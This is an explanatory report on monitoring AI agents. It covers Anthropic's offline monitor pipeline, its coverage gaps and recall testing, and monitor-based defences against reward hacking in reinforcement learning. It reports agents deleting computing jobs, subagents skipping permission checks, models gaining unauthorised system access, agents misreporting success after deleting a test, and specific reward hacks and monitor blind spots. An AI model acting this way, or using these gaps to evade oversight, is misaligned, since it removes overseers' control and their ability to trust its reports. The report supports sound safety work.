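Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a larger pipeline that checks agents the company's staff use internally. It works offline, after an agent has acted. When the update came out, the pipeline had two monitors, both based on Claude Opus 4.6.

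The first monitor reads only completions, which are what the model writes in one turn, including its reasoning. The second monitor also reads the prompt, which for an agent normally contains the user's request and the earlier steps. In the pricing example, the first monitor might detect the agent's plan to change the test, but only the second could check whether the user had allowed it. The second monitor reads everything the first flags, plus samples of its own.

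Reading every prompt in full takes a lot of compute for the same reason that storing them takes a lot of space. In the 100-step run used earlier to estimate log sizes, a monitor that did this would process at least 50 times as many tokens as one that reads only completions, which is a good reason to sample.

The table shows the sampling rates for most internal users. The last column gives the number of bad cases needed for a 95% chance that the monitor reads at least one, assuming independent sampling.

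| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled | Bad cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with reasoning, most common agent scaffolds | Completion | 100% | 1 |
| Tool calls that take an action, same scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% | 11 |
| Other completions with reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion | 5% | 59 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
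| All traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

A 25% sampling rate lets the monitor see more than 25% of actions, because each prompt usually repeats the earlier steps and the monitor can read an action when it samples any later one. If ten actions follow, the chance that it samples the original action or one of the ten is 1 − 0.75¹¹, or about 96%. The last action in a run has only a 25% chance of being sampled, unless the completion monitor flags it. The lowest sampling rates would almost certainly miss a rare problem, though they can reveal a common one.

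The update reports that the completion monitor flagged 1.2% of monitored internal traffic. The second monitor flagged 0.3% in an early version and 1% after Anthropic let it reason before giving its verdict. The results table does not state the unit. For the completion monitor it is probably a single completion, so 1.2% is probably not the share of runs with an alarm. If the unit is a completion, a run with 100 completions would produce 1.2 flags on average.

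A second stage removes common kinds of false alarm, summarises the rest and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 traces a week. For the second monitor, this stage filters out 95% of the flags. If that monitor checked a million prompts in a week and flagged 1%, the filter would reduce 10,000 flags to 500, and researchers could still read only about a tenth of them.

The filter also loses true alarms. In two incidents, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached the researchers, probably because the second stage focuses on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. When Anthropic planted five test transcripts in a day's traffic, the second stage forwarded four, but five transcripts are too few to establish its recall. Anthropic also regularly changes the filters without measuring how the changes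 affect recall. The pipeline did find several of the most important dangerous actions by Mythos Preview, as well as some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

### Changes by August 2026

Anthropic's August Risk Report describes much the same design, in which the newer Claude Opus 4.8 reads prompts and completions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of that document, roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach this monitor at some point. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that the 0.02% sample is not consistent and that the pipeline excludes some non-coding work, although Anthropic keeps logs of most of it. thezvi argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of being checked, however harmless it seems.

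thezvi also reports that the second stage now cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases lost most of the true ones. Keeping one false alarm in 185 is almost exactly the 0.5% in the worked example. The example's other assumption, that the second stage keeps 90% of true alarms, looks too generous by comparison. If it kept half, the cascade would catch 4.5 of the ten bad traces with full coverage and 2.7 with 60% coverage.

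In April, Anthropic argued that missing coverage was probably like a fixed reduction in recall, because its model was unlikely to know where the gaps were or to exploit them reliably. The 60% row in the worked example rests on a similar assumption. But bad traces can be more common in unmonitored work even if no model is trying to avoid the monitor, because an unusual setup may both bypass monitoring and give an agent more freedom.

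In one case from the August report, an employee whose AI use was outside the monitoring system gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted many jobs, and staff discovered the agents because of the damage. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It says newer blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

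A single setting can also create a large gap in coverage. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's outside contractors produced about 133 million exchanges while a flag intended for internal use disabled the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the same flag turned off the recording of alarms. Anthropic later searched the saved transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse. A developer who counted only alarms could have mistaken the gap for good behaviour. Comparing the number of exchanges produced with the number scored would have revealed the gap.

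An outsider needs considerable access to make that comparison. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that focused partly on estimating what fraction of OpenAI's agent activity the company monitored. Rein and Kaufman had access to the company's code and monitor settings and interviewed about a dozen staff. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so it is not an independent check of the report's coverage figures.

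At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The same document describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Checking afterwards or blocking beforehand

Offline monitoring cannot prevent the action it detects. How much this matters depends on the delay and on whether someone can undo the damage. If a reviewer finds the pricing agent's edit the next day, the developer can restore the test and discard the score. But it may be impossible to recover deleted jobs or make a published password secret again.

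Detection can take months. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from US Representative Casar's office. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

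It has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. An alarm blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Blocking tends to slow a run down because the agent can't continue until each check finishes. A judge that takes 0.6 seconds per step adds a minute to a run of 100 steps. A probe adds almost no delay, so it makes a good first stage. Sampling is much less useful for blocking, because a monitor that checks a quarter of all actions lets the other three quarters through unchecked. An offline monitor with the same sampling rate will probably still detect a repeated problem. Offline monitors can also wait for spare computing capacity and read the whole run, including later steps that may explain an odd command.

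False alarms are also a bigger problem for blocking than for review after a run. In review, a false alarm takes a few minutes to check. If each alarm ended the task, a 1% false positive rate per step would stop 63% of harmless 100-step runs, assuming independent errors. A rate of 0.05% would still stop about 5%.

Asking a person to approve each action has a similar problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Offline reviewers can also miss real problems. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. The worked example assumed that reviewers recognise every bad trace they read. If they recognised 80%, the expected catch with 60% coverage would fall from 4.9 to 3.9.

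SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's offline internal monitor checked tens of millions of coding traces in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. That is a manageable workload of about 46 alerts a week, close to the number of traces Anthropic's researchers read. However, the number of alerts does not measure how many bad traces the monitor missed. OpenAI says a faster version could eventually check actions before they run.

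A developer can use both blocking and offline monitoring, with different thresholds. Blocking makes sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting shared data or sending credentials to another computer, because these are rare enough that even a fairly cautious monitor would seldom interrupt ordinary work. Edits to a test file are common and easy to reverse, so an offline monitor can flag them more freely and leave the decision to a second stage whose input includes the user's request.

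## Testing whether a monitor works

The worked example assumed that the first monitor catches 90% of bad traces, but a developer would struggle to confirm that figure, which is the monitor's recall. Precision is easy to measure, because reviewers can read the flagged traces and count how many are bad. Measuring recall also requires knowing how many bad traces the monitor missed, and the developer doesn't know this because nobody reads the traces that raised no alarm.

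### Why missed cases are hard to count

Reviewers can look for bad traces that the monitor missed by reading a random sample of unflagged traces. Suppose they read 1,000 in the worked example and find nothing wrong. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of the unflagged traces could still be bad. That is almost 3,000 traces, and the monitor caught only nine, so its recall could be as low as 0.3%. To show that the monitor catches at least half of the bad traces, reviewers would have to read about 256,000 unflagged traces without finding any bad ones. At five minutes each, this would take about 21,000 hours.

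Serious cases can be much rarer than ten in a million. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. If those four were the only ones, someone reading transcripts at random would have to read more than half of the 481 million for a 95% chance of finding even one.

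Milder misbehaviour is common enough to study directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In a case close to the pricing example, one agent had to update a set of tests, deleted one that it failed to convert, and reported the tests as converted. At that rate, a random sample of 2,500 sessions would contain about 50 cases of serious misrepresentation, enough for a rough estimate of recall on natural misbehaviour. Developers have to get test cases for sabotage in other ways.

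### Substitutes for natural cases

A developer can generate as many bad traces as it wants from a model organism, and it knows what the model's hidden habit is. But it can only train in habits that someone has thought of, and deliberate training may make a habit more frequent or more blatant than one that arose by accident. In one of its monitor tests, Anthropic used three model organisms, all versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to undermine the company. Anthropic had not explicitly trained them to conceal this, so they were probably easier to catch than a model that hides its aims.

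Synthetic traces are easier to produce than natural ones, because a developer only has to instruct a model to misbehave. But Anthropic points out that a model may be more likely to write about a secret instruction it was given in the prompt than about a hidden goal it acquired in training. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may therefore do better on synthetic traces than on natural ones.

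Past incidents provide real test cases, but only those that somebody noticed. Testing a monitor on incidents it found itself is circular. Incidents discovered through damage or a user's complaint make a fairer test, though they are probably more conspicuous than those still undiscovered. Developers also tend to adjust a monitor after an incident, so replaying that incident mainly shows whether the adjustment worked.

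Random samples avoid this selection and can contain failures that nobody thought of. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the models that score its training runs and audits. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random, by text search, or in other ways that did not depend on a model's score, and found few important misses. This is reassuring only about common failures, because 50 hours of reading at five minutes per transcript covers just 600 transcripts. Even if all 600 were chosen at random and contained no failures, up to 0.5% of the remaining transcripts could contain one.

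Reviewers can use their time better by reading a larger share of the traces that scored just below the threshold, as long as they also read some of the others and weight the results. If they read one in ten of those just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest, each bad trace they find counts as ten in the first group and 1,000 in the second.

### Anthropic's results for its offline monitors

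Anthropic's April 2026 update gives detection rates for both of the company's offline monitors. Anthropic tested the first, which reads only completions, on the three model organisms, on reasoning from SHADE-Arena runs in which the agent had a secret side task, and on synthetic reasoning.

| Test set | Unit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | Conversation | 3 of 3 |
| SHADE-Arena, runs selected for stealth | Conversation | 96% |
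| SHADE-Arena, direct discussion of the secret goal removed | Conversation | 97% |
| Synthetic reasoning about high-stakes actions | Single completion | 72% |

Anthropic produced the synthetic reasoning by telling a model to play a misaligned character. That model had been trained not to refuse requests. The company attributes the lower rate to passages in which the model considers a misaligned action and then rejects it. In this test, the monitor gave its verdict without reasoning first, and it sometimes did not flag these passages even when Anthropic thought the signal was clear enough to catch.

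The pricing agent might write that it could change the expected value to 100, decide that this would be cheating, and fix the discount instead. A reviewer looking for harmful actions would not want that run flagged, but a developer looking for early signs of bad tendencies might. The 72% therefore depends partly on what Anthropic wanted the monitor to catch.

The different units may also explain some of the gap. A conversation contains many completions, and the monitor needs to flag only one. If it caught 72% of incriminating completions and its misses were independent, it would flag 98% of conversations with three such completions. A monitor that catches only 72% of incriminating completions could therefore produce the 96% and 97% rates for conversations. Those rates also cannot be paired with the monitor's 1.2% flag rate on ordinary traffic, which is probably a rate per completion.

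The second monitor also reads the prompt. Anthropic tested an early version that gave its verdict immediately and a later one that reasoned first. The table shows some of the results.

| Test set | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Real transcripts with reckless behaviour or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Transcripts from an internal exercise in which people played the attacker | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
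| Minimal-LinuxBench, runs that completed a secret side task | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard | 90% | 87% |
| MonitorBench Hard after 200,000 harmless tokens | 68% | 63% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

Reasoning helped a good deal on Minimal-LinuxBench, a private test that Anthropic considers closer to its own work than SHADE-Arena. But the later version of the monitor also flagged more than three times as much ordinary traffic, so some of its gain may come from flagging more readily rather than from better telling good runs from bad ones. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to compare the versions at the same false positive rate.

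The monitor missed more in long runs. On MonitorBench Hard, a benchmark for monitors, the later version's recall fell from 87% to 63% when harmless text came before the suspicious part, and to 32% when another 200,000 harmless tokens also came after it. Anthropic considers the last condition less realistic because its monitor reads a session many times as the session grows.

METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers, acting in place of a model, was sometimes able to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort.

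### The model organism that the audit missed

Anthropic has also tried out its pre-release audit on model organisms, in four exercises. The audit detected the misaligned models in the first three.

The fourth involved a model trained to insert bugs and flaws into code, but only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The audit did not detect this behaviour, but Anthropic's monitoring flagged it, and the monitors Anthropic uses during reinforcement learning flagged the model's training data.

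An audit has to create the conditions under which a model misbehaves, whereas a monitor only has to recognise the behaviour when it happens, so a developer has good reason to use both. However, Anthropic says its current internal work does not trigger this behaviour, so the monitor presumably read traces that researchers had produced for the purpose. The model also had not been trained to hide its habit from monitors or from people who asked about it. Anthropic does not say how many traces the monitor read or what share it flagged.

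In an earlier study of Anthropic's audit method, an automated auditor identified seven of ten models that had instructions to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was holding back effort on research, which could pass for ordinary lack of ability. Monitoring is a weaker backup here, since Anthropic excludes strategic sandbagging from its estimate that the monitors catch most kinds of misbehaviour.

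### How little a small test establishes

If a monitor's true recall is r and its results on different traces are independent, it will catch all of n bad traces with probability rⁿ. The usual lower confidence limit after a perfect score is the recall for which this probability is 5%:

r = 0.05^(1/n).

For five catches in five trials, r is about 0.55. A monitor that misses almost half of all bad traces would still catch all five in one out of 20 such tests. The table gives the lower limits for several results, including some of Anthropic's.

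| Result | Recall is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% |
| 5 of 7 | 34% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 45 of 46 | 90% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

Given these limits, the small sets provide no evidence that either of Anthropic's two versions is better. The reasoning version caught one more staged transcript and one fewer real one. The Minimal-LinuxBench result is more informative because its 93% comes from 69 runs, which supports a recall above about 85% on similar runs.

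Repeated measurements can make a sample look larger than it is. Anthropic ran its monitor three times on each of the 20 MonitorBench transcripts. This gives 60 verdicts, but a monitor that misjudges a transcript once will often misjudge it again, so the uncertainty is closer to that of 20 cases. Similarly, a thousand conversations with three model organisms could measure recall on those three models quite precisely but reveal little about recall on a fourth.

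A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the test traces are easier to recognise than natural ones, the interval around the result will be too high, no matter how many test traces the developer collects.

### METR's October 2026 review

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In METR's October review of this part of the report, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

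The quality of the evidence helps explain that order. To rely on alignment training, the reviewers would have needed good evidence that the models would not attempt something catastrophic, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. To rely on safeguards, they would have needed good evidence that monitoring would catch an attempt, but examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

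METR had raised a similar doubt earlier in the year, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but questioned whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough. It worried that evaluation awareness had weakened the results and pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

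Reassurance based on a model's limited capabilities has to be re-established for each new model. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview completed secret side tasks undetected in about 3.8% of SHADE-Arena runs with long chains of thought, up from roughly zero for earlier models. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. However, a model may be excellent at programming and still be poor at acting secretly. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that models may be better at covert action than it believes, and that such abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

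Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review "relatively lightweight". They had only the internal report to go on, so they could not run the monitors or draw their own sample of transcripts. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not alter any conclusion.

METR had much more access for its November review of a different section of the same report, which covered AI systems automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A review of monitoring would benefit from similar access,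 particularly to unflagged transcripts.

### A procedure for testing monitors

To test a monitor meant to catch agents like the one in the pricing example, a developer first decides what counts as a bad run, then sorts the test cases by type of behaviour and keeps some types out of development. For example, the developer could write the judge's prompt using examples of edited tests and hard-coded answers, and save altered scoring programs and padded task lists for the final test. A random split would put every type in both halves and hide failures like the one Kezendirane found, where Gemini caught most of the known exploits but none of the 25 runs with padded lists.

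Anthropic's test of its training monitor also shows why the type of hack matters. The monitor detected about 90% of the reward hacks in the test often enough for them to be treated as severe problems. Its misses were concentrated in certain kinds, such as doing only the part of a task that the grader checks. A monitor can therefore reach 90% across hacks and still have very low recall on some of them.

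The next step is to set the false positive rate, for example at 1% of harmless runs from recent real work, and to check it on new harmless runs. If 50 of 5,000 raise an alarm, the true rate probably lies between 0.7% and 1.3%. Every monitor compared should have the same false positive rate, measured over whole runs of realistic length.

The test should then cover the whole pipeline. The developer mixes bad traces into ordinary traffic without telling the reviewers and counts how many end in a correct human verdict. Testing only the first stage would have missed the problem in Anthropic's pipeline, where two mass deletions of computing jobs raised flags that never reached a researcher.

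Each detection rate should be reported with its own confidence interval and the number of independent cases behind it. If a monitor catches 27 of 30 runs with edited tests but only 3 of 10 with altered scoring programs, its combined recall of 75% hides the difference between 90% and 30%. The results support a recall above 76% for edited tests, but only above 9% for altered scoring programs. Reviewers should also keep reading random unflagged runs, because the test set contains only the types of misbehavior its designers thought to include.

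The developer has to repeat the test whenever the model, its tools or the monitor changes. Traces from older models are not enough to test a monitor for a new model, which may write down less of its reasoning or misbehave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

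A retest also needs enough cases to reveal a decline. If each version is tested on a separate set of traces, the developer needs about 200 bad traces per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90% to 80%. If only the monitor has changed, both versions of it can score the same traces. This usually takes fewer cases, and reviewers can read the traces on which the two versions disagree.

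## Monitoring reinforcement learning runs

During reinforcement learning, the model's weights change after each batch of attempts, so a developer cannot retest the monitor after every change. Even a small academic experiment can produce 100,000 attempts, far too many for people to read. Developers can also feed the monitor's alarms back into the reward, which changes what the model learns and may change how well the monitor works.

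### How a rare hack becomes common

Many training procedures compare several attempts at the same task. In GRPO, a widely used procedure, the model makes a group of attempts, and each reward r becomes an advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

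Suppose the agent makes 16 attempts at the pricing repair. One changes the test and earns a reward of 1, while the other 15 fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the hack gets an advantage of 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If eight of the other attempts had repaired the discount, the hack's advantage would be only 0.9, the same as for each legitimate repair. A single undetected hack therefore has the most influence on tasks the model rarely solves.

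A monitor's precision is lowest when a hack is still rare and would be easiest to stop, and it rises as the hack spreads. If a monitor catches 80% of hacks and flags 5% of harmless attempts, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct when one attempt in 1,000 is a hack, and 94% are correct when half of all attempts are hacks.

The large number of attempts partly makes up for this, because a developer can track the alarm rate without reading each alarm. In 10,000 attempts without hacks, this monitor would raise about 500 alarms. If 1% of attempts were hacks, it would raise about 575, an increase of more than three standard deviations. In a batch of 256 attempts, the same change would add about two alarms to the usual 13, too few to distinguish from normal variation. The method also assumes a stable false positive rate, but that rate may change as the model changes.

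### OpenAI's 2025 study

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) describes an early test of monitoring on a real training run. The model being trained, from the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, was learning to write code by adding features to existing programs so that all the tests passed. GPT-4o, a weaker programmer, monitored it during training.

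During the run, the model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every training environment (a task together with its tools and grader). One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised a signal that made the testing software skip tests. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, so they could measure the judge's recall when it had access to the model's reasoning and when it didn't.

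| Hack | Recall, actions only | Recall, reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

Precision was 81% without the reasoning and 77% with it. The recall figures cover only two hacks that were simple enough to find with a text search, and the researchers had no such check for other hacks. Both precision figures understate the monitor's true precision because they count correct alarms about those other hacks as false.

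The researchers noticed the early exits on their own at the same time as the judge flagged them, and they think they would have noticed the skipped tests soon after the judge did. The judge was probably more useful for hacks that worked on only a few problems, such as recovering the reference solution from a compiled file that someone had forgotten to delete.

Later work supports the finding that reading a model's reasoning helps detect hacks, though the benefit varies. It was large in *Terminal Wrench* and apparently small in METR's reward-hacking tests. In other experiments, described below, the reasoning behind some hacks looked normal, and judges that read it missed most of those hacks.

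Penalising flagged reasoning can also make it less informative, so OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against putting strong pressure on the reasoning.

### What to do after an alarm

| Response | Effect on training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the environment | The hack stops earning a reward | Takes time, and fixes only the flaws that someone has found |
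| Discard the attempt | The attempt does not change the weights | Hacks that the monitor misses still earn a reward |
| Penalise the attempt | Flagged behaviour becomes less likely | Honest attempts that raise false alarms are punished too |
| Only record the alarm | None | The hack can spread until someone acts |

In the group of 16 attempts, discarding the hack leaves 15 attempts with a reward of 0, so all their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the developer gives the hack a reward of −1 instead, its advantage changes from 3.9 to −3.9, and each honest failure gets an advantage of 0.26. The penalty discourages the hack, but it also slightly encourages repairs that do not work.

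Repairing the environment is the only response in the table that removes the cause. OpenAI did this with both widespread hacks, and the hacking rate quickly dropped each time. But Baker and colleagues point out that if developers fix only the flaws that the monitor reveals, the hacks it misses continue to earn rewards. They had found no evidence of this effect, but it would be hard to detect without a second way of finding hacks.

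Anthropic says it does not train directly against its monitors, although it does act on their results. When a monitor reveals a subtle problem, researchers look for the cause and build a simple test that reproduces it. They then develop a fix using training data unlike either the test or the original cases. They do not use the monitor in this work, so it can still provide fairly independent evidence of whether the fix succeeded.

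Before finishing Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic added environments that penalise agents for gaining unauthorised permissions or destroying data to get round an obstacle. These environments give no reward for completing the task, so a model gains nothing by misbehaving more discreetly.

### Comparing responses on a small model

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) made the most thorough comparison so far in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B without written reasoning in three environments that reward it for the wrong thing.

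In the coding environment, the model earns a reward of 0.5 for code that runs and another 3 for passing the tests, but it can replace the function that runs the tests. In the medical environment, it earns 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. In the third environment, it writes short biographies and earns more for including more facts, so it can raise its score by inventing some.

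The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, numbers that determine chance events such as the order of the training problems. A coding run had 400 steps of 256 answers each, or 102,400 in total. The researchers counted a run as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if the model had become less than half as good at solving problems as it was before training.

Without a monitor, all ten coding runs on the standard problems ended in hacking. When answers flagged by a probe or a judge were penalised, most runs still ended in hacking, and the models solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole. The models trained with the probe did slightly worse than before any training.

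Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors that made random mistakes. A simulated monitor with 90% or even 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Real monitors make systematic mistakes, so the kinds of hack they miss keep earning the full reward and become more common, whereas a monitor that makes random mistakes doesn't consistently miss any one kind.

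The rewards help to explain how accurate such a monitor has to be. A successful hack earns 3.5, and an alarm subtracts 3. If the monitor has an accuracy of a and the model can honestly solve a share s of the problems, the average rewards are

hack: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a).

If the monitor's accuracy is a = 0.9 and the model can solve a share s = 0.35 of the problems, a hack gets a reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt gets 1.25. The two rewards are equal when a = 1 − s/2. By this estimate, the monitor needs an accuracy of more than 90% if the model can solve 20% of the problems, but only about 76% if it can solve 49%. The estimate is rough because GRPO compares attempts within each problem, not across all of them.

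Easier problems reduced hacking. Six of ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking on a dataset where the untrained model solved 49% of problems, compared with all ten on the standard dataset, where it solved 20%. This difference alone is modest evidence, since a split at least that uneven would happen about 9% of the time if the datasets were equally prone to hacking. But hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easier problems, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, and the models solved about four percentage points more of the test problems after training. Doubling the length of the runs on the easy dataset changed little.

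Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking at all. Larger ones suppressed it better, but when the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's or judge's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalizing them avoided some of the problems with penalties when a probe did the flagging, though some of those runs still ended in hacking. Discarding had no advantage over penalties when a judge did the flagging.

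A judge's accuracy before training did not predict how well it would work. Four judges had similar accuracy beforehand, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained with Qwen3-235B solved 12.7%. Letting the judge reason first made one of these two judges more accurate at the end of training and the other less accurate.

The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the alarm threshold, used easier problems, chose a stronger judge, and discarded answers flagged by probes instead of penalising them. The last column shows the change in the hacking rate in percentage points, relative to training without a monitor.

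| Environment | Monitor | Ordinary penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In the medical environment, both monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. The biography probe did much worse, catching only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during the run, although it had caught 68% of the invented content in its training data.

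The threshold can be lower here than the earlier advice about false alarms suggests, because a false alarm does less harm in training. Nobody has to read it, and the developer loses only one attempt out of many thousands. A 10% false positive rate is therefore tolerable, even though it would overwhelm a team of reviewers. The argument is stronger for discarding flagged attempts than for penalising them, since penalties on honest work also teach the model something false.

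All these results come from a single small model and from loopholes that the researchers knew about. A developer with a larger model might get quite different results, and could rarely afford ten runs to find out how much those results depend on chance.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A model can use a loophole and still write reasoning that looks like an honest solution. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) instead look at how much reasoning the model needs to earn the reward, which should be very little if the loophole is easier than the task.

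Their method, TRACE, shares its name with an unrelated benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues. It cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, such as after 10%, 20% and 30% of the text, and forces the model to answer each time. For mathematics problems, the researchers sampled five answers at each point and averaged the reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used.

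Suppose there are four equally spaced points, the last at the end of the reasoning. An honest model might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, because it needs nearly all its reasoning to find the answer. A model that copies the answer from the prompt might earn 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1. Averaging the four values gives approximate scores of 0.3 for the honest model and 0.9 for the one that copies.

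The threshold is the model's average score before training. This choice requires no labelled examples of hacks, but it assumes the original model did not already use the loophole.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on small models trained with four loopholes. In one, each mathematics problem's number was also its answer. In another, the grader accepted any negative number, and the model learned to work through the problem normally, then put a minus sign before the result. The table gives F1 scores, with ranges across different models. The judges were Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code.

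| Loophole | Judge reading the reasoning | Early answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer in the prompt | 0.52–0.76 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Mathematics, any negative number accepted | 0.39–0.83 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Code, solution in the prompt | 0.05–0.16 | 0.59–0.65 |
| Code, any program containing "else" accepted | 0.46 | 0.59 |

In these tests, the hacks and the honest answers came from different models, so a detector could score well partly by telling the models apart. But early answers also worked better than the judge when all the answers came from one model. On mathematics problems with the answer in the prompt, the early-answer method had an F1 score close to 1, compared with about 0.7 for the judge. Stronger judges than these 2024 models would probably narrow the gap, though they would still have to rely on reasoning that shows little sign of the hack.

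The scores can also help a developer find an unknown loophole. The researchers trained a model on data in which the problem number matched the answer for about a quarter of the problems. They split the model's responses into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and asked a language model what distinguished them. The language model identified the problem numbers, but failed to do so when the researchers grouped the responses by the judge's verdicts instead.

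The method is much harder to apply to agents. With ten cut-off points and five answers at each, a developer has to generate and grade 50 extra answers per attempt. For the pricing agent, each extra answer would require letting the agent finish the job in a fresh copy of the program and then running the tests. A developer could do this for a small sample of attempts, but nobody has shown that the method works on long tasks. A model can also get a high score without cheating, because it can answer an easy question or guess a multiple-choice answer without much reasoning.

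### Finding when hacking began

If hacking has already spread, the developer needs to know when it began so they can choose an earlier checkpoint. The starting point is especially difficult to find when a judge model awards the reward for open-ended work, because the score may rise either because the answers are getting better or because the model has found something that raises the score without improving them.

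Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which the two can be separated. They compute the reward as

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b,

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge, and b is 1 if the answer has a particular feature and 0 otherwise. The feature might be praise for the answer itself. A poor answer with a clean score of 0.3 then earns 0.8 if it praises itself, more than a better answer that earns an honest 0.6.

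The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in eight such settings, and hacking emerged in six. They defined its onset as the step at which the reward had moved clearly away from the clean score and many high-scoring answers had the favoured feature. Because this definition depends on thresholds, they tried 12 combinations of them and took the most common result.

Hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It began earlier when the favoured feature tended to accompany good answers from the start, because training then reinforced both together. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but the order of onset was the same on both datasets.

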